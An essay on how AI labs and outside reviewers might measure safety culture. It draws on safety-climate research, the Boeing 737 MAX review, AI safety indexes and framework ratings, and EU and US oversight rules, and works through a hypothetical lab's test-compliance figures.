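Staff judge the priority of safety mainly by what they see in their own team. *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found that a company's overall climate affected behaviour only through the climate of each work group, and that groups in the same company could differ a lot. Zohar's later talk, *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries* (2016), reported that in the 413 high-risk work groups from that research, only 19% of daily discussions and 66% of observable behaviour were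 safety-oriented by the companies' own rules. Morrow (2009) compared three aspects of safety climate among American rail workers and found that the tension between safety and getting the work done had the strongest link with how safely they said they behaved.

A chief executive may sincerely want every model tested while a team leader praises whoever ships first. To find out whom its engineers listen to, a lab could ask them what their manager did the last time a required test threatened to delay a launch. It could also ask whether delaying a launch over a bad test result would help or hurt a colleague's chance of promotion, then compare the answers with the promotions it made.

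### Boeing's policies and Boeing's staff

After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing set up a board safety committee, a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, and a company-wide safety management system. Congress ordered an outside review in 2020, and an expert panel carried it out from March 2023 to February 2024.

The panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys by the company and two unions, and more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. Interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of Boeing's board, and included staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the company.

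Boeing's safety system followed the international and American frameworks on paper, but many employees didn't know its purpose or their part in it. The documents were complicated and kept changing, and one revision of the main manual described its changes only as "Major Rewrite". Boeing counted how many people completed their safety training but didn't measure what they could do afterwards. The panel did think the courses had improved by their third year, when they used realistic scenarios.

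Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about problems. This suggests they trusted their managers, which could be a good sign, but the company didn't consistently record what managers heard. People who filed reports didn't always learn the outcome. Some managers could end up investigating reports from staff whose pay and promotions they decided, which made employees hesitate to report anything.

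The panel also looked at Boeing's executive pay. Product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022, when the company's policy was to "make safety our top priority". In August 2023 Boeing changed those words to "safety is our foundation".

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Its evidence is limited. The panel describes its methods as mainly qualitative, the report doesn't say how many people held each view, and some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Still, reading the documents alone would have given a much more favorable impression of Boeing than talking to its staff did.

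### What outsiders can see of AI labs

No public review of an AI lab appears to have included close to 250 interviews, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts judged evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

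The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. The answers can reveal policies that a company hasn't published, but they come from the company itself, so they don't show what its engineers believe.

The most useful parts of the index for judging culture compare what companies say with what they do. The reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, for example, but had undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. They also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match how their companies behaved commercially or what they told legislators.

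In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks, based only on their text, against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%. Eight companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA had the highest risk culture score, 75%, because its framework describes safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, and risk-aware habits in daily work.

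Nobody checked whether NVIDIA's engineers had ever taken part in a drill. xAI got 50% on risk culture, partly for saying that it might survey its employees, and 75% for its promises to protect people who speak up. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The two assessments measure different things, so both could be accurate, but someone who read only the first would get a misleading impression of the company.

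Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a rating of a company's written framework may not reflect what the company does. A company with good habits and a short framework will score too low, and one that writes well but does little will score too high. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. Ratings like these could even make frameworks less informative, because a company can raise its score by adding a paragraph.

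### What regulators ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to asking about staff. Measure 8.3 commits them to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and gives these examples of indicators:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks.
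- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so, and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- It doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe is true.

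This list is better than most companies would write for themselves, because an empty inbox or negative survey results would count against them. But it sets no minimum scores and leaves out whether staff think the framework is right. An engineer could understand the whole framework, feel free to criticise it and know whom to write to, but still think it is just for show or far too weak.

The American commitments are vaguer but have deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

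Meeting the December deadline will show that the teams and auditors exist. How much the auditors learn depends on what the companies let them examine. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues rated, outside reviewers checked "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". These reviewers could confirm that an engineer ran a test, but not that the engineer tried hard to find problems. Auditors would learn more if they could interview engineers without a manager present and compare the answers with launch records.

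### Four things to measure

A lab doesn't need a long list of indicators. It could start with these:

| | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The share of staff who think the reason for a rule overstates the danger, understates it or gets it about right | The people who disagree may not answer, or may have left |
| Understanding | The share who apply the rule correctly to a case they haven't seen | People can understand a rule and ignore it |
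| Behaviour | The share of launches that finished every required test before anyone approved them | Engineers can run a test without trying |
| Response to concerns | The share of concerns that got a reasoned reply before the decision, and the share that changed something | Staff may have stopped raising the serious ones |

Each measure needs a second check. For behaviour, the lab could pick ten finished tests at random and have another team repeat them without seeing the original results. If the second team finds a dangerous ability in three models that the first team had passed, the first team ran its tests but not well enough. It may not have cared, or it may have lacked skill or time.

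The lab should ask people who raised concerns whether they would do it again, and check their pay and assignments a year later. Some Boeing employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf told the panel that after they reported interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them work they hadn't asked for.

### When agreement rises and the tests still don't happen

A hypothetical lab surveys its 500 technical staff, and all of them respond. In the first year, 300 (60%) accept the reason for the cyberattack test. The lab then rewrites its memos, trains staff and answers their objections, and a year later 400 (80%) accept it. In both years, 15 of the 50 launches that require the test go ahead without it.

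The lab seems to have won over a fifth of its staff, but its launches are no safer. It may have mostly persuaded people who don't work on launches. Suppose 100 of the 500 staff work on launches, and 50 of those accepted the reason in both years, while the number who accepted it among the other 400 rose from 250 to 350. The survey total would still rise by 100, even though opinion hadn't changed among the launch staff, who run the test.

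The number of staff who agree could also rise without anyone changing their mind. If 100 sceptics left and the lab replaced them with 100 people who already agreed, the number would again rise from 300 to 400. The lab can check this by surveying the same people from year to year, with an outside body holding the key that links each person's answers.

Engineers may also agree with the test but be unable to run it. The quickest way to find out is to look one by one at the 15 launches that went ahead without it. Perhaps in nine of them the team asked for the test, but the machines it needs were busy until after the launch date. In four, a vice president waived it. In the last two, the engineers thought it was a waste of time. Better arguments might have helped with those two launches, and perhaps with the vice president, but the lab mostly needs more machines.

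If the lab buys them and the number of skipped tests falls from 15 to 12, the drop could easily be luck. A fall to six would be much harder to explain by luck. The lab should also check which launches still skip the test, since one untested model with ten million users matters more than several untested small tools.

Compliance can also rise while agreement doesn't. If the lab wrote software that blocked any launch without a finished test, skipped tests would fall to zero, but agreement could stay at 60%. Customers would probably be safer. However, the lab would gain little internal legitimacy, and the software couldn't make anyone search hard for a dangerous ability.

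### Whose culture is it?

The Boeing panel borrowed its idea of safety culture from the psychologist James Reason, who wrote that such a culture "can be socially engineered" by making its components and putting them together. The sociologist Susan Silbey criticises this view in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), arguing that culture grows out of what people do together and that nobody can install it to prevent accidents. People who try usually end up measuring the attitudes and behaviour of individual workers, often those with the least authority. They overlook differences in power and conflicts between groups with legitimate interests.

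The invented lab could easily make this mistake by sending its engineers on another course after 15 skipped tests, although they hadn't set the launch dates, decided how many machines to buy or signed the waivers. A fair check would cover the people who made those decisions, for example by counting the waivers each executive signs and asking what they gave up to get a test done on time.

Reason and Silbey disagree less than that one phrase suggests, because Reason also wrote that a safety culture emerges gradually from practical measures. Silbey's criticism is a reason to be careful about blaming skipped tests on individual engineers' attitudes, but not a reason to stop counting those tests.

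### When everyone accepts a false reason

A lab could do well on all four measures and still be wrong about the danger. Suppose every engineer believes that the cyberattack test protects hospitals, can explain how, runs it before every launch, and gets quick replies to questions. But the test gives the model two-year-old hacking tools, and a criminal with newer ones could do what the lab has told everyone is impossible. The lab could also overestimate the danger. Perhaps no amateur could get the model's attack program into a hospital's network, and the lab delays 50 launches a year for nothing.

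A staff survey would not reveal either mistake, because the staff believe what the lab told them. Shuttle engineers and managers also followed NASA's procedures and believed they had done everything they could. The lab has to test whether the rationale is correct, for example by paying outsiders to try to prove it wrong with the newest tools, and by comparing predictions made before each release with what happened afterwards.

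If the outsiders succeed, the lab should tell its engineers. Agreement might then fall from 80% to 50% in the next survey, which would be a good result because the engineers would have changed their minds for the right reason.
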